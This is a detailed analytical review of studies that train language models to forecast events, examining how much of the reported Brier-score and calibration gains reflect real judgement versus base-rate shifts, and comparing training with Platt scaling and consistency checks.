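Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about as many parameters as OpenForecaster-8B, improved the most. Training on OpenForesight raised its accuracy on the 302 questions by 25 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. It overtook both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v3, the model that had written the training questions. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B also improved.

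Chandak and colleagues attribute the size of this gain to Llama's weak initial performance and to how readily it responded to reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had already been through reinforcement learning on other tasks before its release, and Llama-3.1-8B had not. Some of Llama's 25-point gain may therefore come from general skills that help with forecasting, such as reasoning before answering and finding the relevant facts in five passages. A model could also learn these skills from questions about the past. Training a control model on the same questions with shuffled answers, as Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger did for their ranked forecasts, would show how much of the gain depends on real outcomes.

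They also measured the effect of more data by training Llama-3.1-8B on OpenForesight subsets of different sizes. They trained for a long time on each subset and tested the checkpoint that had done best on the validation questions. Accuracy and Brier score both kept improving as the subsets grew. Because the small subsets also got long runs, the advantage of the larger ones shouldn't just reflect more training steps.

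This is encouraging for the use of generated questions, which are easy to produce in large numbers. A stronger model such as Qwen3-8B may not benefit as much and might stop improving sooner, because a model that starts far behind has more to learn from each additional question.

### From one question format to another

The final training mix contained about 2,000 yes/no questions because of an earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B. Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, on 20,000 free-form questions made from Forbes articles, or on 10,000 of each. They tested each version on the 207 validation questions from the Guardian and on Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025.

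| Training questions | Free-form Brier score, Guardian (higher is better) | Yes/no questions, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | Did not improve |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on either format mainly helped with questions in that format, while training on the mixture helped with both. With 207 questions, the standard error of a free-form Brier score is roughly 0.02, so the difference between 0.086 and 0.004 is convincing, but the difference between 0.086 and 0.065 is not. In practice, the mixture did about as well on free-form questions as free-form data alone.

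The comparison is somewhat unfair to yes/no training, because Qwen3-8B may already have known the outcomes of many of the older Manifold questions.

Accuracy on the free-form questions rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%, or about six questions out of 207. If the untrained model had kept its answers but stated 19.3% confidence in each, its Brier score would have been 0.193² = 0.037 instead of −0.009. With accuracy of 22.4% and that same figure stated as the confidence in every answer, the score would be 0.050. The remaining 0.036 of the gain in Brier score requires higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

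Of the total gain of 0.095, lowering the stated confidence to a sensible average would have gained 0.046 on its own, and 0.013 came with the extra correct answers. A model's Brier score can therefore rise a lot while its knowledge of what will happen improves only a little. These figures do not prove what training taught the model, because the untrained model may already have had some ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

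### From generated questions to human-written ones

For yes/no forecasting, the most useful test is whether training on generated questions helps with questions that people wrote. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-32B on 500 generated questions and 293 Metaculus questions. They used no validation set and did not choose among versions of the model, which removes one common source of inflated results.

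| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: ECE | Generated: Brier | Generated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The Brier score fell by 27% on Metaculus and by 19% on the generated questions. The gain was larger on the Metaculus questions, which people wrote, so it isn't limited to the style of the training questions. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions concern more prominent events, on which there is more to read beforehand. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model helped only slightly on Metaculus and not at all on the generated questions, so less random variation can't explain the result.

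The untrained model is a weak baseline, however. Its Brier score of 0.247 on Metaculus is barely better than the 0.25 a constant forecast of 50% would get, and its log score is worse than that forecast's. The test forecasts start in February 2025, so some of the events may have happened before Qwen3's release that April. The untrained model's scores suggest that it recalled few of them, if any.

#### Mantic's model and its value in an ensemble

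Mantic, which started from a stronger position, reported in a guest post for Thinking Machines that training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8 out of 100 on yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. This moved the model from below all the leading general models in the comparison to marginally above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

Mantic chose this tournament over a more recent one, from autumn 2025, whose questions it considered lower quality because strong and weak forecasters scored more alike on them. This is a reasonable way to find a sensitive test, but it means the gain might look smaller on the autumn 2025 questions.

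The trained model was also useful in combination with others. Averaging forecasts helps when they differ. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their two scores by exactly (a − b)² / 4. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, the improvement is 0.01 whatever the outcome.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so combining them helped little. The best combination of five forecasts Mantic found had two from its own trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how replaceable each model was, Mantic removed it and chose the best combination again. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by Mantic's model.

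Mantic appears to have set the weights using the same test questions on which it measured the benefit, which would overstate that benefit. But the trained model's 40% weight is probably too large to be a quirk, and the model also got about half the weight in two smaller combinations. Training on outcomes seems to have produced a forecaster that makes different mistakes from the general models, which makes it useful in a combination even when its own score only matches theirs.

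### Retraining another model with the OpenForecaster method

*AlphaBet* contains the only outside test of the whole OpenForecaster method. The researchers applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, using 52,183 newly generated free-form questions. During training, the model read up to five prepared passages and could not search, but in testing it had to do its own research with the same tools as the other agents. The FutureX questions in this test are a newer set of 343, with forecast dates from March to May 2026.

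| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier (95% interval) | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 (0.749–0.792) | 30.6% | 0.680 (0.662–0.699) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 (0.685–0.777) | 51.3% | 0.612 (0.561–0.664) |
| Trained with the OpenForecaster method | 42.8% | 0.765 (0.719–0.809) | 52.6% | 0.583 (0.545–0.622) |
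| Trained with AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 (0.574–0.677) | 57.9% | 0.528 (0.483–0.576) |

On the original Brier scale, where lower is better, the OpenForecaster method worsened the score by 0.034 on Forecast-Dojo and improved it by 0.029 on FutureX. Neither change is established by these numbers, and in both cases the intervals for the trained and untrained models overlap widely. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both models forecast the same events and comparing them event by event would be more precise. Still, the method did not produce the clear gain it had produced for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

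*AlphaBet* attributes the model's worse score on Forecast-Dojo to a lack of practice at research. After training with prepared passages, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4, so it based its forecasts on less evidence. This probably did some harm, but the paper's experiment with saved articles suggests a limit to how much. In that experiment, all of the untrained model's research improved its score by about 0.1. Losing a third of the tool calls might therefore worsen the score by about 0.03, or less if the first few searches find the most useful articles. That could explain the worse score only if training brought no improvement in judgement to offset it.

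The way the researchers converted the model's answers may have hurt its score as much. The model gave one answer and one probability, as it had in training, but Forecast-Dojo scores a probability for every listed outcome, so the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes. Suppose five candidates have true chances of 40%, 35%, 15%, 5% and 5%. A forecaster who reports all five has an expected Brier score of 0.69. One who can report only the favourite at 40% is assigned 15% for each of the others and has an expected score of 0.75. This loss of 0.06 comes from the conversion, not from a poorer understanding of the race, and is larger than the whole deterioration on Forecast-Dojo.

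This would also explain why the FutureX results were different. On FutureX, the model used each question's own answer format, and about 40% of the questions were yes/no, for which a single probability is the whole forecast. On Forecast-Dojo, only 40 of the 230 test events had two outcomes, and the average event had about eight.

Other differences from the original method could matter as well:

- The training set had no yes/no questions. In the experiment with formats, free-form training alone did not improve Qwen3-8B's forecasts on Metaculus.
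- The weights changed only once for every 1,024 questions. The original method worked in batches of 256 questions and updated the weights several times per batch, so each pass through the data involved many more updates.
- The researchers chose the version to test by its results on generated news questions, which may not have been the best version for market questions.

The comparison with *AlphaBet*'s own method is also uneven. That model was trained on Polymarket events with the same tools and answer format as the Forecast-Dojo test, while the OpenForecaster version had not been trained on any of the three. The experiment suggests that skill learned from prepared passages may not carry over to a search agent without further training, but it is only weak evidence that questions made from news are worse training material than market questions.

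### How much of the gain is learning to say no

In most sets of yes/no forecasting questions, far fewer than half resolve yes. A model that initially overestimates the chance of dramatic events can therefore improve its score a lot by lowering all its probabilities, without learning anything about which events are more likely. Scoring a constant forecast at the base rate shows how much a model can gain this way.

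On Mantic's test, a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. That score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes and that the best constant forecast would have scored only slightly higher. The untrained model already scored far higher, at 38.6, so training did more than teach it the base rate from scratch, though some of the seven-point gain could still come from correcting a tendency to forecast too high.

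In the study of five scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, a constant forecast at the base rate of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the log or Brier reward lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.186 to about 0.165, which more than doubled its lead over the constant forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039.

Some of that extra lead must come from better calibration alone. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.110, and its probabilities were too high on average. If they had been 11 percentage points too high on every question, correcting that would have lowered its Brier score by 0.11² = 0.012, more than half the total gain of 0.021. In the researchers' own statistical analysis, lower bias similarly accounts for about 60% of the estimated gain under both rewards.

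The rest is harder to explain by a general shift towards no. AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so it stays the same if a model lowers all of them without changing their order. AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.740 on average across three training runs with each of the two rewards, which is a modest improvement in telling likely events from unlikely ones.

#### The same check on Future-as-Label

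A similar calculation is possible for the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*. Suppose someone had shifted each bin of the untrained Qwen3-32B's forecasts to match how often its events happened. Shifting a bin lowers its Brier score by the square of the gap it closes, and the average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, which was 0.218. The improvement would therefore have been at least 0.218² = 0.047, compared with 0.068 from training. About 0.007 of the 0.047 would come from fitting ten bins to chance variation in 293 questions. The remaining 0.04, about 60% of the gain from training, needed no better judgement of individual events. On the generated questions, the figure is slightly lower.

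Turtel and colleagues compared their model with larger and repeated versions of Qwen3, but a constant forecast would have been a harder baseline to beat. On the generated test questions, forecasting 27% every time would match the trained model's Brier score of 0.198 if about 27% of the questions resolved yes. In the later question set, which the researchers made by the same procedure, 27.0% of training questions and 28.5% of test questions resolved yes. If the 500 earlier questions were similar, the trained Qwen3-32B did about as well as the constant forecast, and the much larger Qwen3-235B did worse. On the Metaculus questions, a constant forecast would match the trained model if it were set at about 23% and that share resolved yes.

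The same issue applies to Chandak and colleagues' Metaculus test. They put a naive forecaster's accuracy on its 449 questions at 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. Always answering no would be right about 77% of the time on a set like Mantic's.

The pattern is similar for questions with many outcomes. Without any articles, the untrained GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.801 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. *AlphaBet*'s training improved the score to 0.765, mostly by stopping the model from being confident without evidence.

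The gains still have value, because giving dramatic events too much probability makes forecasts worse, and the Brier score should reward correcting this. But someone could make much of the same correction in an afternoon by fitting a single adjustment to the untrained model's forecasts on old questions. Reporting the adjusted score next to the trained model's score would show what reinforcement learning adds. Testing on questions with a different share of yes answers would also help. The known shares here all lie between about 19% and 29%, so a model that had learned to lean towards no would look good on all of these sets.

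### Where these models stand in late 2026

The general models in these comparisons are now old, and AI forecasters have improved greatly since. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, from which Mantic took its test questions, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the lead had fallen to 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935).

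The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals. Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

There is little sign that training on resolved questions caused this progress. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the most successful recipe in tournaments had been a ready-made model combined with a system for gathering information. To its knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically for forecasting. It credited the progress mainly to better general models, and secondarily to better systems around them. Mantic's own entry, which had no such training, beat the Metaculus community's forecast and most of the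 professionals in autumn 2025.

Mantic may have changed its approach since then. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard that has Mantic's bot fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, but the leaderboard doesn't show which model the bot uses. The developers of the leading general models may also train them on forecasting questions without announcing it.

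*AlphaBet* applies the method to a newer model, GLM-4.5-Air. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model scored 0.626, level with the 0.624 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting. On FutureX it was somewhat behind, with 0.528 against 0.497. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so these results are more evidence that the method can help a model catch up with others than that it can produce a leading forecaster.

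Foresight-v3, from the company behind *Future-as-Label*, is the clearest candidate for a leading system with specialised training. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported in July that the model ranked fourth on ForecastBench, with an index score of 67.7 against 69.3 for the median superforecaster. The ranking is more impressive because the model runs on a single GPU. The company does not describe the training in its announcement, but the model's name matches "Foresight Learning", the company's term for training on resolved events. However, the company is reporting on its own product, and it acknowledges that leaderboard positions change daily. ForecastBench also last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions, so it has to adjust for question difficulty when comparing the panel with the model. The ranking shows that a small specialised model can compete near the top, but not how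 much of its performance comes from the training.

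## Whether calibration carries over to other tasks

A model that learns to give sensible probabilities for elections may also become more careful about its answers to chemistry questions. The uncertainty differs because nobody knows the result of a future election, while a chemistry question already has an answer, so the only doubt is whether the model got it right. But the model produces an answer and a probability in both cases, so what it learns on one task could help on the other. Turtel and colleagues showed that gains on generated questions extend to human-written ones, but both sets contained forecasting questions.

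### OpenForecaster-8B on general benchmarks

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, without giving it any articles to read, on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects. They report that forecasting training improved the model's calibration on all three.

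Chandak and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier workshop abstract, that the training "reduces hallucinations, as measured using SimpleQA". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In later versions, they claim only that better calibration can be used to reduce hallucinations, for example by replacing an answer with "I do not know" if the model gives it a probability below 10%.

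Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 factual questions. It gives 60 answers a probability of 5%, and 3 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 40%, and 16 of them are right. The rule removes the first group, which contains 57 wrong answers and 3 right ones. A second model also gets 19 answers right but gives every answer a probability of 19%. It is just as well calibrated, but the rule removes none of its answers, so all 81 wrong ones remain.

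The rule is also of little use on multiple-choice questions. A random guess is right 25% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, which normally has four options per question, and at least 10% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. A calibrated model would therefore almost never give its best answer a probability below 10%. A higher threshold would help only if the model gave its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones.

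### Calibration without discrimination

The second model in that example is calibrated but has no discrimination, like the forecaster who gave each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. The table compares three models that are each right 40% of the time. The AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, counting ties as half, and the Brier score is the ordinary one, so lower is better.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
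|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 70% on half the answers, 10% on the rest, both accurate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The second row has no calibration error and half the Brier score of the first, but the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC shows this directly. The Brier score shows it only when compared with the score of a constant forecast at the model's accuracy a, which is a(1 − a), or 0.24 here.

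Forecasting training could easily improve calibration just by lowering the model's confidence across the board, because Qwen3-8B starts out overconfident on questions that it mostly gets wrong. Lower confidence would also help on SimpleQA, where small models are usually wrong, and on any other benchmark where the model was overconfident. Chandak and colleagues claim only that calibration improves, which is equally consistent with lower overall confidence and with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On forecasting questions, part of the improvement did require higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, so some of that ability may carry over.

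### Training on factual questions

Damani and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination on tasks outside their training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with a reward for accuracy and calibration that uses the same formula as the free-form Brier score. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

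| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The results below are averages over the six datasets. Training for accuracy alone made the model assign near-certain confidence to nearly all its answers. Adding the calibration term to the reward halved calibration error and improved discrimination compared with the untrained model.

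The trained model's average ECE of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.23 that an equally accurate model would get by assigning 56% confidence to every answer on every dataset. That model would have a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.50, so the trained model's advantage is clearer on those two measures.

The table gives the results for each dataset. Its last column is the Brier score the trained model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that dataset.

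| Dataset | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after | Brier after | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
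| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

On TriviaQA, both calibration and discrimination improved a lot. On GPQA, the ECE fell by more than two thirds, but the AUC was 0.55 ± 0.05, so the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Almost all of the GPQA gain came from generally lower confidence. The same may be true of the OpenForecaster result, since GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

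On CommonsenseQA, the opposite happened. The trained model separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than before, but its calibration became much worse. Since it answered 91% of the questions correctly, most of its calibration error of 0.30 must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where it answered only 12% correctly, most of the error must come from overconfidence. If nearly all the error on each dataset ran in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy. The model seems to have kept a level of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it only slightly for harder or easier ones.

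The trained model clearly beat the constant forecast only on TriviaQA. The comparison is hard on the model, because using the constant requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new task in advance. But it does show how much of the remaining error comes from overall confidence that is too high or too low.

One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud, but the three models each gave a different wrong name. The untrained model gave its answer with 95% confidence, the accuracy-trained model with 100%, and the model trained for calibration with 25%. The lower confidence makes the last response more useful, though it would still pass a 10% confidence threshold.

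#### Does the starting model matter?

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model OpenForecaster-8B was made from. Its average ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.17, and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.6%, but training for accuracy alone raised it just as much. Qwen3-8B can therefore learn discrimination that carries over to new tasks. This makes a real gain for OpenForecaster-8B more plausible, but training on forecasting questions might not improve discrimination as much as training on HotpotQA did.

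Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, after first training it to imitate another model's written analyses of possible errors. On five other kinds of question, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. It often worked out the right answer but then put an apparently random number in the answer field. When the researchers added an instruction not to do this, accuracy recovered to 49.8% and ECE rose slightly to 0.21. Reports of better calibration on a new task should therefore also give the accuracy.

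Training a model to abstain was less effective. Damani and colleagues gave one model a full point for a right answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. This reward only teaches a model to tell whether its confidence is above or below 50%. When they required the model to answer every question and state its confidence, it had an average ECE of 0.35 and an AUC of 0.59 on the six datasets.

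### Correcting probabilities afterwards

It is much cheaper to leave the model alone and correct its probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and applies

new log odds = a × old log odds + b.

a and b are fitted to questions with known answers. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, and a negative b lowers all of them. With only two numbers to fit, a few hundred questions are usually enough, and the calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

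Platt scaling can correct large errors in a model's confidence if the answers given higher confidence are also right more often. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 80% to answers that are right 10% of the time. With a = 3.75 and b = −7.4, Platt scaling maps 90% to 70% and 80% to 10%.

Platt scaling with a positive slope a keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. If the model assigns 90% to every answer, Platt scaling can only change every 90% to the same new figure. It can't replace a wrong name with the right one. Using a single correction for all questions can also do harm, for example by making forecasts less extreme when they were already accurate.

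The gains on forecasting questions are worthwhile. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a synthesis of Metaculus's work and other research, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. In another study it covers, Platt scaling improved the score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward improved gpt-oss-120b's score by 0.021 in the comparison of five scoring rules. The models and questions differed, so these figures don't show which method is better.

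#### A partial comparison with training

Damani and colleagues tested more elaborate corrections than Platt scaling. After training a model for accuracy alone, they trained a classifier of the same size to estimate, from each question and the first model's response, the chance that the answer was right. Unlike Platt scaling, this classifier can give different probabilities to two answers that had the same confidence score from the first model.

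| Method | ECE on HotpotQA | AUC on HotpotQA | ECE elsewhere | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training, then a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy training, then a simple probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Joint training for accuracy and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The probe is a small linear formula that estimates the chance of a right answer from the first model's internal activity. On HotpotQA, the classifier was almost as good as joint training. For the models trained on mathematics, the classifier did better than joint training on familiar problems, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. Joint training did better on unfamiliar tasks, mainly in discrimination.

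The researchers also used reinforcement learning to retrain the accuracy-trained model's confidence statements without changing its answers. On unfamiliar tasks, this gave an ECE of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.57, about the same as the classifier's. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers reinforce each other. That is plausible, but this model had already learned to express certainty about everything, which may have made it a poor starting point.

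The comparison is unequal because the classifier approach trains and runs two large models instead of one. It also leaves out Platt scaling, the alternative which needs the least computation. A fair test for forecasting would use the same resolved questions to train one copy of the model and to fit Platt scaling's parameters, a and b, for an untrained copy. It would then compare the two methods' Brier scores and AUC on new forecasting questions and on a benchmark such as SimpleQA. A second comparison would have to equalise the computation, perhaps by averaging several forecasts per question from the Platt-scaled model.

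A correction fitted on forecasts may not suit other tasks. If a model is right on 20% of forecasting questions and 90% of common-sense questions, a correction that lowers its confidence on forecasts will lower it far too much on common-sense questions. Results from Damani and colleagues suggest that training has a milder form of the same problem. Training and correction may therefore work best together, with training to improve the ranking of answers and a quick correction to adjust the level of confidence for each new task. The correction still requires some questions with known answers from that task. Xu and colleagues say that calibration when the questions change needs more work.

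### Consistency on questions running to 2028

Nobody can check the calibration of long-term forecasts yet. Even large human projects resolve few questions. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. But researchers can check immediately whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues did this on yes/no questions that resolve as late as 2028, using ten checks that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had developed. The model again had no articles to read.

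Three of the checks are:

- **Negation.** The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- **Consequence.** If one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely. A country can't be more likely to join the European Union by 2027 than by 2028.
- **AND.** The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. It also can't be lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 100%.

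The arbitrage measure treats the forecasts as prices. Suppose a model gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%. A trader could sell a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20 and would have to pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. The actual measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market that pays according to the log score. For an event with probability a and an opposite with probability b, this is

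−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For 70% and 50%, it is 0.043, the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B's average on the negation check in one version of the results.

The frequentist measure tests whether an inconsistency is larger than random error would explain. For forecasts a and b of a question and its negation, it is roughly the gap between their total and 100%, divided by √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)). Forecasts of 55% and 55% give 0.14, while 15% and 95% give 0.24. Both pairs add up to 110%, but the second scores worse because a forecaster should make smaller errors near 0% and 100%.

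#### Two sets of results

The paper's text reports overall improvements of 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist measure. A table in one version of the appendix gives the same figures, but another version gives 15% and 4%, as does the researchers' own summary, *OpenForecaster*. In the table below, a minus sign means fewer violations after training.

| Check | Arbitrage, higher set | Frequentist, higher set | Arbitrage, lower set | Frequentist, lower set |
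|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −78% | −59% | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | −66% | −31% | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −50% | −27% | −33% | −17% |
| Negation | −32% | −11% | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | −44% | −19% | −15% | −4% |

The lower figures are probably the newer ones. The appendix with the higher figures divides 865 test questions by month, but the final test set has 302, so the appendix seems to describe an earlier stage of the work. *Curating the Future*, the ICML version, claims better consistency in its abstract but gives no figure there.

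The large gains on the AND and consequence checks appear in both sets and are the most reliable part of the result. The overall improvement is safer to quote as 15% and 4%, and the 4% is small enough to doubt without a margin of error. The claim that training made the model more consistent about events and their opposites has no reliable support, since in the lower set it became much less consistent.

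The percentages also don't show how small some of the original violations were. In the higher set, the untrained model's arbitrage score was 0.016 on AND and 0.010 on consequence, compared with 0.043 on negation. If it started from the same scores in the lower set, training worsened the negation score by about as much as it improved the other two combined.

A general shift towards low probabilities could explain this pattern. A model that answered 20% to every question would pass the AND, consequence and paraphrase checks perfectly, because it would never rank events in the wrong order. It would fail the negation check badly, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to only 40%. OpenForecaster-8B learned mostly from questions on which its best answer was usually wrong, so it may have learned to give low probabilities even for questions about whether something will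 *not* happen. One could test this explanation by checking whether training pushed the model's average total for an event and its opposite further below 100%.

FutureSearch found that more consistent forecasting agents also tend to be more accurate, and proposed using consistency to rank agents before any questions resolve. That relationship may not hold when comparing a model before and after training, if training makes its forecasts more similar to each other. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten consistency checks, including negation, without knowing anything about the future.
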